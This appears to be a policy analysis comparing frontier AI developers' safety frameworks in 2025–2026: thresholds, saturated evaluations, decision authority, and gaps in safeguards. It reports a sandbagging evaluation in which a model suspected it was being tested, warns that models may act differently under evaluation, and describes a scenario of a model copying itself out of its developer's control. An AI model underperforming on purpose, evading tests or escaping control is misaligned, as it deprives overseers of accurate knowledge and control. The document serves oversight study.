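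In the 2025 cases, developers put safeguards in place before anyone had proved that the models could do the harm. Acting this early risks a false alarm, in which a developer restricts legitimate researchers because of an ability the model does not have. It also removes one reason to find out whether the model has the ability. Anthropic says it may analyze a threshold in less detail when the matching safeguards are already running, because the answer then matters less to its overall assessment. That is a sensible use of testers' time, but it leaves little evidence for anyone who later wants to relax the safeguards or judge how close the next threshold is.

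Acting on uncertainty is also much easier when the response already exists. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic only had to keep its current protections on. OpenAI's decision about Astra was harder because it meant pausing work until new controls were ready. A developer facing a pause has a motive to conclude that its tests have ruled the ability out. The strength of a "cannot rule out" trigger therefore depends on how much evidence the developer requires before drawing that conclusion, which frameworks rarely quantify.

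### Tests that models have outgrown

Developers now have less evidence for ruling an ability out because models have saturated many of the tests, scoring so close to the maximum that the scores no longer distinguish strong models from one another. Developers can still use a saturated test to confirm that a model is capable, but not to show that it falls short of some higher level.

Hacking tests saturated especially fast. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had saturated OpenAI's professional-level set of capture-the-flag exercises, so the company did not run it on the Pro version. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a public set of similar exercises, because models already scored about 93%. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's collection of narrow hacking tasks every time, under a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write). AISI keeps the cap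 low partly so that the results remain measurable. Without it, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes its tests of general software skill as nearly saturated, even after METR expanded them. According to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, too wide a range to show whether it had crossed a threshold of, say, 20 hours. In biology, Anthropic dropped tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated.

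Developers have replaced these tests with longer and more realistic ones. OpenAI runs models through 15 attack scenarios on emulated networks and counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5.5 passed 14. Since that test was also close to its limit, OpenAI relied on a more open-ended one to separate High from Critical, in which the model searched for flaws in widely used, well-defended software in campaigns lasting several days. GPT-5.5 found credible leads but turned none of them into a complete working attack. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model was High but not yet Critical.

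A search of real software has no maximum score, so models will not saturate it in the usual way, but a failure may mean only that the testers stopped too early or set the model up badly. Anthropic has had to rely on even looser evidence because many of its objectively scored tests are saturated. It looked at whether progress was accelerating, a measure it calls noisy and backward-looking, and at reports from employees who used the model, which it calls subjective. Late in its testing of Mythos Preview, it also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

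A better test may not help if the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately score badly on a test where scoring below 50% would have served its interests. The model scored 99.6%, but in 52% of the samples it showed clear signs of suspecting an evaluation, and some of its responses named the kind of test. It may have scored well because it recognized the test.

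### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Two releases in April 2026 allow a rare comparison of how developers respond to similar test results. AISI had built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The attacker begins with access to the network, which nobody is defending. No model released before 2026 had completed the whole attack.

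Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the task in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model High, introduced safeguards and launched a program to give vetted security professionals wider access. Mythos Preview completed the task in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues judge that this also met OpenAI's definition of High, but it crossed no threshold at Anthropic, which had none for cyber.

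The figures are less settled than this account suggests. OpenAI's system card gives GPT-5.5 1 success in 10, and AISI later reported 3 in 10. For Mythos Preview, AISI first reported 3 in 10 and later 6 in 10, because it had tested two versions of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the conflicting comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to the difference between these versions. The partners who received Mythos Preview got the stronger version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

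Ten attempts are also too few for a precise comparison. If the two models were equally good, a gap as wide as 2 against 6 would appear about one time in six. A second AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The change between versions matters more for triggers. AISI's first published result came from a weaker model than the one partners used, and AISI warns that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A test schedule tied to new model names would miss such a change.

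OpenAI's threshold was not triggered in April either. The company had treated its models as High in cyber since GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.5 stayed within that level. OpenAI expanded its safeguards because the new model was "a step up", and limited large-scale vulnerability research and the chaining of exploits to vetted users. Under the threshold, OpenAI had a continuing duty to keep the risk sufficiently low, but its staff had to judge how much more protection a stronger High model needed.

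Anthropic had no such duty for cyber. Its earlier policy had listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but had not yet set a threshold or safeguards for them. Version 3.0 dropped the category on February 24, 2026, the same day employees began using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model that needed a cyber entry in the policy. The timing does not show that one decision influenced the other.

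Anthropic nevertheless acted cautiously. Because of worrying early signs in training, it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, its first such review. In later testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic then decided against general release and gave the model to a few partners for defensive work. This response was stricter than OpenAI's, and Anthropic said its policy had not required it.

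A developer can therefore notice a danger and respond well without a trigger, much as the senior commanders in Joint Staff J7's paper often decided from a broad assessment. But Mythos Preview was an easy case in one respect, because its abilities were striking enough to notice without a threshold. A model that improved a little with each version might never have prompted such a meeting.

The episode is less reassuring for outsiders. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, outsiders could have called the decision reckless, but they could not have pointed to a cyber threshold that Anthropic had ignored. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* disputed the charge that the policy had "failed to gate this release", suggesting that Anthropic had found specific threats, not the runaway growth in general ability that the policy was for. That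 defense is weak, because the policy also covers specific threats such as chemical weapons and until recently mentioned cyberattacks.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum. Any model that completes The Last Ones at least once, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance, would need stronger safeguards. Both April models would have met this condition. To keep the result from depending on one lucky attempt, they would also require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. This adds no protection, because a single success always puts the lower end of their chosen interval above zero. Requiring two or three successes would prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, but the rule would trigger later. Anterola and colleagues also chose the test after both models had passed it, and harder tests will have to replace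 it as models improve.

Their method does help explain why a restricted release was a reasonable response to the stronger model. They calculate expected annual harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. They then adjust for access, setting public access at 1 and vetted access lower. On their central assumptions, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in harm a year, and a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring that harm below $1 billion. Most of the inputs are their own guesses, so the dollar figures deserve little weight. The structure of the calculation is more useful because it separates capability from access, and a developer can control access even after training has produced a surprise.

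Anthropic later made a similar distinction in its products when it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk cyber and biology tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and doesn't have those safeguards. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 still has no cyber threshold.

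## Who makes the decision

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, somebody had to weigh the evidence and order the restriction. Even a test score above a published threshold has no effect until someone with authority acts on it. A military plan assigns each decision point in advance to one commander, and decisions beyond that commander's authority go to a higher headquarters.

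The decision owner for an if-then commitment is the person or body with authority to declare a trigger met and order the response. Outsiders need to know who that is so they can hold the owner responsible for a bad decision and judge whether the owner would lose something by making a good one.

### Anthropic's chain of approval

Suppose Anthropic's testers suspect that a new model can replace one of the few specialists able to design and deploy a novel biological weapon, which is the company's higher weapons threshold. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic would address the question in a risk report, its periodic assessment of catastrophic risks. The report goes through four steps:

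1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risk and draft the report, which discusses whether the model has crossed the threshold.
2. Other employees look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model.
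4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that Anthropic created to help choose its directors.

The criticism stays with the report when it goes to the board, so nobody can easily claim later that no one objected. But the board and the trust normally hear of the decision after the two executives have made it.

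The Responsible Scaling Officer is the Anthropic employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives reports of violations. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and makes judgment calls about what it means. The officer and the chief executive must both approve a launch, so the officer can presumably block one that the chief executive wants. Anthropic does not say this outright or explain what happens if the two disagree. Military staffs avoid this problem by giving the decision to one commander.

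Anthropic makes an exception when an argument about marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to what other developers' models already pose, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the trust must then both approve the risk report. This resembles referring a decision to a higher headquarters, except that it depends on the company's reasoning rather than the size of the danger. The two executives can approve a very dangerous model on their own if they trust its safeguards, but they need the extra approvals for a less dangerous one if their case is mainly that competitors' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic has some reason to single out this argument, since almost any company in a close race could use it to justify almost anything. But Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major" role.

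The four steps also apply to risk reports, not to individual releases. Anthropic may release a model between reports without completing all four steps, but it needs the officer's approval and, if the model is significantly more capable, the separate risk analysis. If employees start using a risky new model between reports, the next report has to discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This review can help the company learn from a mistake, but it happens too late to prevent it.

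### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Its staff run automated tests and compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study. It then reviews a second report, on safeguards, and can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI calls these last three "decision points", though a military staff officer would call them possible answers at a single decision point.

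The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or a designee. Leadership makes all final decisions and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. In an emergency, OpenAI can fast-track a report, and the chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

OpenAI's arrangement is close to the military one, in which a staff advises and one commander decides. OpenAI states that its board may reverse a decision or order a different course, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. However, no type of decision goes to the board automatically, so the directors have to notice a problem and choose to step in.

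OpenAI has since added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing the most serious risks for EU purposes. It refers readers to the chain described above for details of how the company decides on deployments.

Outsiders could see little of that chain when OpenAI used it for Astra in August 2026. In its account of the pause, OpenAI wrote "we determined" without saying who made the decision. Readers could not tell whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended the pause or whether the board had taken part. OpenAI also described the evidence it wanted before restarting its largest training run, but did not say who would judge that evidence.

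OpenAI was clearer about its 30-minute rule for security alarms, which leaves the pause to the teams that receive the alarm. A decision that fast has to be made by people close to the event. OpenAI does not say which team prevails if they disagree, but this matters less here because pausing is the default.

Google DeepMind publishes the least about who makes its decisions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, describes a five-step process from identifying a risk to deciding whether to accept it. An unnamed "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. The same function can approve a small private release without a full capability assessment. In a one-paragraph section on governance, the company says it has clearly allocated responsibilities but does not list them.

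In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, considered this edition an improvement overall but objected that it leaves out who can block a deployment, how escalation works and what happens when teams disagree. Google (2026) partly addresses this objection in an update on its responsible-AI work. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, alongside a council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, its parent company. The forum may be the "governance function" in the framework, but Google DeepMind does not say so there.

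Google DeepMind may well have a good chain of command that its employees understand. That would be enough for a military plan, which only the force itself needs to follow, but with a public commitment, outsiders also need to know who makes the decision.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal experts, with criticism from other staff | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with outsiders as needed |
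| Who declares the trigger | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, by approving the risk report | Safety Advisory Group, subject to leadership's final decision | *Blank* |
| Who orders the response | The same two; board and trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or a designee | "The appropriate governance function"; the Launch Review forum approves releases |
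| Who can overrule | *Blank*, except that the board and trust can refuse approval in marginal-risk cases | The board | *Blank* |
| Who can rewrite the rule | The board, after consulting the trust, on a proposal from the same two executives | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse it | *Blank:* unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |

Directors generally have authority over executives, whatever a safety policy contains. If the policy does not mention the board overruling executives, the company has not told the public when or how directors would use that authority.

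The last row matters because a company can escape an inconvenient trigger by changing the rule. Anthropic's executives need board approval to change theirs, while OpenAI's leadership can change its rule through the same process it uses to apply it. Board approval is not a very high barrier, however, since Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### The cost of declaring a trigger

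In the port example, a commander who ignores a report that the launchers have moved puts his own trucks at risk. By contrast, if an AI developer declares a trigger late, other people may suffer much of the harm, but if it declares one early, the developer itself has to fund the safeguards and accept the delay.

The costs can be large. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures. Outside experts cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. Forlini also reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

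*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic cited its own conflict of interest as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one, which could have misled the public about the risk. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on the company, though it also helped justify a change the company wanted.

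A decision from the same month shows how the incentive could work. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped both the threshold and the requirement in its new policy.

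This is not evidence of bad faith. Anthropic disclosed its doubts and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. But the company had to make a subjective judgment, and one of the two answers would have meant more work. Honest people in that position can lean toward the easier answer without noticing.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a partial counterexample, because the company declared a trigger that required it to spend time and money. Two circumstances made this easier. The Hugging Face attack had already drawn attention to what OpenAI's models could do, although OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. OpenAI was also able to release the model later, with stronger protections that its *Safety overview* describes. The episode is consistent with Anthropic's view that developers will declare triggers more readily if the consequences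 are bearable.

Anthropic responded by reducing those consequences. Crossing a threshold no longer commits it to a halt in most circumstances, so it has less to lose by admitting that it has crossed one. Outsiders may get a more honest report of the danger, but they can count on less action in response.

The policy now also gives the two executives an incentive to argue that the safeguards are good enough in absolute terms, because they need approval from the board and the trust if they admit that their case rests heavily on marginal risk. Williams and Freund saw a similar problem in the old policy, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. They thought Anthropic would be tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

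### Checks inside the companies

A company can also keep the consequences of a trigger the same and give other people more power to question the decision. Anthropic did this on April 29, 2026, when it strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can now request an outside review of any risk report. Anthropic must get the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the trust regularly. Without such a request, Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

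These powers provide information, usually after the executives have made their decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust see a report. For now, a critical review would embarrass the company, but the policy does not let the trust stop a release because of one, so the trust would have to rely on its influence over the board.

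Employees are another check, since they may know about a problem long before any director does. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting violations and protecting those who report them. It added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Staff can take a complaint to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate.

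These channels work best for clear breaches, such as a missed deadline. If an employee believes that a model has crossed a threshold but the executives have decided otherwise, the executives may have judged badly without violating the policy. The officer also has the authority to interpret the policy, which makes a violation harder to establish.

Anthropic promises to show each full risk report to at least 200 employees, any of whom could raise concerns. Before July 2026 it had promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It reduced the number to protect sensitive information, and the rest of those staff now receive a lightly redacted version. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with some limits on sensitive information.

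Audits might catch failures that no employee reports. Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the required sixfold buffer. Anthropic published these findings, so a self-review can produce embarrassing results. But it also judged for itself that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it relaxed the rules on timing and buffers in the same update.

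Anthropic now promises regular internal reviews and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The outside reviewer could confirm that the chief executive received the staff's criticism of a risk report, but would not judge whether he was right to reject it. An internal audit team that reported directly to the board could examine such decisions all year. The company does not say who carries out its internal reviews or whether the results go to the board.

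OpenAI's directors have a legal obligation that addresses the conflict of interest more directly. In decisions about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders. This rule was among the concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when the company restructured, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). It helps only if the directors intervene, because OpenAI's framework otherwise leaves the decision with the chief executive. A director could also sincerely believe that the mission requires the company to stay ahead of its competitors.

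Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic require its board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. Directors also care about the company's success, so this would not remove the conflict of interest. But it would bring in people who are less involved in the launch, and do so before the release. This requirement is also closer to military practice than the marginal-risk rule, because the most consequential decisions would go to a higher authority whatever the executives argued.

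### Decisions that no single company can make

A company's board has no authority over its competitors, but all three developers have written rules that depend on what competitors do. Only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety does it promise to match their risk reduction, and to delay its most capable models until it does. Google DeepMind recommends very high security for models that could automate the work of its research teams, but insists that the whole field must adopt it. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than that developer.

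Each of these rules might be sensible for the company that wrote it. Together, though, the companies resemble three task forces that share the bridge, each waiting for firm evidence about the others before it commits to the longer road. Somebody would have to find out what all three were doing and then give the order.

Anthropic has said it would like third parties to have the authority to determine which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is adequate. Regulators have some of this authority in some places, but no one has it over every frontier developer. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. Forlini noted that leading safety experts had called for something similar in a public letter after the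 Hugging Face attack.

That attack also affected Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI had not named by August 18. None of the five had a part in OpenAI's decisions. After the attack, OpenAI decided which of its work to pause and when it could resume. Its framework gives no role to companies whose systems its models might enter.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that this kind of gap is built into the frameworks. They concentrate on preventing harm within one company and assume that prevention will work. If it fails, the developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments involved have no agreed path for escalation and don't know how the others will respond. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. Several organizations might need to act,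 and they could be discussing the problem together for the first time. Mengesha says the frameworks name decision bodies, but this overstates what Google DeepMind's current edition does.

Mengesha attributes the gap mainly to incentives. Everyone benefits from good preparation, but the company that slows down or keeps people on standby bears the burden. Companies may also prefer vague triggers because these leave managers more freedom. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. The leading AI developers are few and can talk to one another, so they may do better than the players. But their capability thresholds are often vague, so they face similar uncertainty.

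Other fields have dealt with part of this problem. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents. Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a Scenario Response Registry for AI. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organization would file an if-then plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A basic version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Mengesha acknowledges that organizations might file impressive plans without the means or intention to carry them out.

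The registry would be a considerable improvement by military standards, because each organization could learn beforehand what the others intended to do, though it would still lack a commander. Mengesha suggests that participants might post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act once their triggers were met, but does not specify who would determine whether a trigger had been met. If companies still decided this themselves, the bonds would give them one more reason not to declare that their triggers had been met.

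## Whether safeguards are ready before the threshold

A developer's chief executive can order a safeguard into use only if it already exists. For the same reason, military planners want each branch ready, with draft orders, before its decision point arrives. A developer has more flexibility because it can hold a model back while it builds the safeguard, but every week of waiting is expensive.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections come closest to a branch prepared as a military would prepare it. The company began using them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it knew whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It later found that part of the response had been missing from the start.

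### What Anthropic built

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one set of protections against misuse and another against theft of the model's weights. The main defense against misuse is a group of classifiers, themselves language models, that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content as it appears. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, and generated artificial examples of each. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

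Slower, more accurate monitors review the traffic afterward. They can reveal a jailbreak that worked, though too late to stop the answer. The company then generates many variants of that jailbreak and trains a classifier to recognize them, aiming to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks. Organizations with a legitimate need can get an exemption from some of the blocking if they pass checks on their identity, security and record as customers.

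Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that a model would add to the danger mostly by helping someone through many exchanges over a long period. The company therefore focused fairly narrowly on stopping universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past the safeguards on question after question. It did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

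Anthropic says it has more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Many are ordinary good practice, such as requiring two people to authorize access to the weights and allowing only approved software on employees' computers. A less common control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic might expose the theft. This control was still preliminary in May 2025.

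In October 2024 Anthropic released a non-binding plan with four layers of defense against misuse: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to jailbreaks. It switched on all four seven months later. The plan also included two-person approval and the restriction to approved software, but not the limit on outgoing data. Teams were already at work when the plan came out, so the protections took more than seven months to build. Anyone planning the next set of safeguards should allow at least that long.

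Anthropic also decided early, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, to apply the new protections to its next top model whether or not tests showed that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready before the need was certain and to start finding faults in the protections. It kept the option of returning to the older safeguards if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. By Bolton and Prescott's standard, Anthropic handled this very well.

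### A narrower standard eight days before activation

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a capable government had recruited or coerced. The revision excluded all state-compromised insiders and also "sophisticated insiders", which includes employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

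Anthropic argued that these dangers did not call for protection against either group. The weapons threat depends on many people reaching a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Employees add little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. The same standard applied to a threshold for automating AI research, where the company worried about sabotage by the model itself, which can happen without theft.

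Critics objected that a thief might take the weights for their commercial value and that the model could then spread widely. They also pointed out that criminal hackers, whom the standard still covered, often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that doesn't protect against its own staff may therefore be vulnerable to outsiders too. The public also couldn't tell how many employees the new exclusion covered.

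Anthropic's comparison is reasonable, since a jailbreak posted online would reach more people than most thefts. But the company can fix a jailbreak within weeks, while a stolen copy of the model is beyond its control. The timing of the change is harder to defend. If Anthropic already met the old standard, it had no urgent reason to change it. If it did not, it could have kept the standard, admitted the shortfall and given a date for closing it. A military staff may have good reasons to decide that a "passable" road need not carry heavy trucks, but it should decide this well before the week of the move.

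### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had never covered one route to its models. Citing the company's second risk report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

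The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no warning reached a reviewer. The empty logs from these platforms looked the same as logs of harmless use.

Customers had to pass Anthropic's checks to get an exemption, but the contractors had one by default. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have been hired as a contractor, for instance to try to break the models' safeguards.

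The company then had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short.

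That is good evidence about what the contractors did, provided Sonnet 5 could recognize harmful content, but it is worse news about the safeguards. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere. Its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open, rated the risk "very low" without considering the feedback platforms. Anthropic has since corrected the report and now rates the February risk "low". That same month, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as robust as before, without knowing that some of them were switched off.

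Anthropic had tested its classifiers thoroughly, but mainly to see whether a clever person could get past them. It could have found this fault with much less effort by testing every route to the model each week with a request that the classifiers should block. In military terms, the company had no friendly force information requirement (something a commander needs to know about their own forces) for its classifiers, so nobody checked that they were working on every route.

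Contractors on the same platforms exploited another flaw in 2026 to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. In both cases, the company's weakness was in detecting the problem.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, says the longer gap was not a minor incident, even if no harm followed. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expected mistakes at least this bad but did not expect Anthropic to reveal them. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Rivals' silence is poor evidence that their filters were on, because outsiders would not have known about Anthropic's gap if the company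 had kept it private.

### The standards that never arrived

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was out of date. In March 2025 Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define each level's tests one level ahead, because dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups.

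Anthropic still said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4. It could do so because it had described the next level of weapons ability as substantial help to a moderately resourced state program. It had not described in any detail the safeguards such a model would need. According to Williams and Freund, the company never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards before version 3.0 removed them.

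One part of ASL-4 did have an outside standard. RAND, an American research organization, grades the protection of model weights from Security Level 1 to Security Level 5 according to the attackers each level should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and Level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, considers Level 5 impossible at present.

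Since February 2026, Level 4 has been only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need roughly this level once its models could replace scarce weapons specialists or automate AI research.

Anthropic's own protections, which are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, fall well short of that. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company puts state attackers who use new methods out of scope and says that no frontier developer can currently stop them. It also expects protecting its models to get harder as it rents and builds more computing sites, and as legitimate ways of copying a model's abilities are closed off and theft becomes more attractive.

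This candor is useful, because a promise of Level 4 that nobody could keep would mislead governments about how safe the weights are. But without that promise, no if-then commitment covers the most serious kind of theft. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold, so its own recommendation of roughly Level 4 now applies.

### Arguments in place of controls

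Anthropic moved away from lists of controls in two steps. In October 2024 it replaced the specific technical measures in its ASL-3 standard with results to achieve, such as being "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous ability, and general requirements for showing that they were achieved. In February 2026 it went further for future levels, saying that a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a "strong argument" for safety, for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The company still lists the protections it already runs and mentions some measures that a good argument would probably require.

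Anthropic considers fixed lists too rigid while AI is changing so quickly. A list can also give false reassurance. In May 2025 Anthropic could have ticked off classifiers, monitoring and access controls, all of which existed, even though contractors worked without the classifiers. An argument about what people can do with a model has to cover every way of reaching the model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made such an argument but overlooked the same contractors.

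The new approach makes preparation harder. Engineers who know that they will need two-person approval and limits on outgoing data can start work, estimate how long it will take and ask for money. If they know only that the company will need a strong argument, they first have to work out what would make it strong. They may not find out until the model exists, and by then they may be under pressure to meet a launch date and settle for whatever argument the current safeguards support.

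The developer also judges its own argument, which the blogger thezvi objects to in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The quality of the evidence can vary widely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk arguments from that February rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic could have written a list and revised it later. Military staffs also expect their draft orders to change, but they write them anyway because amending a draft is quicker than starting from nothing. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for ASL-3 was not binding, and the company later added to it, but it built most of what the plan described. A similar plan for Level 4 security, with a rough estimate of how long each part would take, would give engineers something to start on and leave the company free to change the plan.

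### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The closest thing to such a plan is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic introduced with version 3.0. It is a public list of goals, most of them with dates, for security, misuse safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic (2026) hopes publishing the goals will act as a "forcing function", because many of them require departments with different bosses to cooperate. The company says ASL-3 had this effect. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because the company cannot meet it.

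Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old versions, so outsiders can compare each target with the result.

| Goal | First target date | Position on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| List what an extremely secure workplace would need, with costs and timelines | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved", without the physical security |
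| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Report on how keeping more user data could improve safeguards | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29; no follow-up goal |
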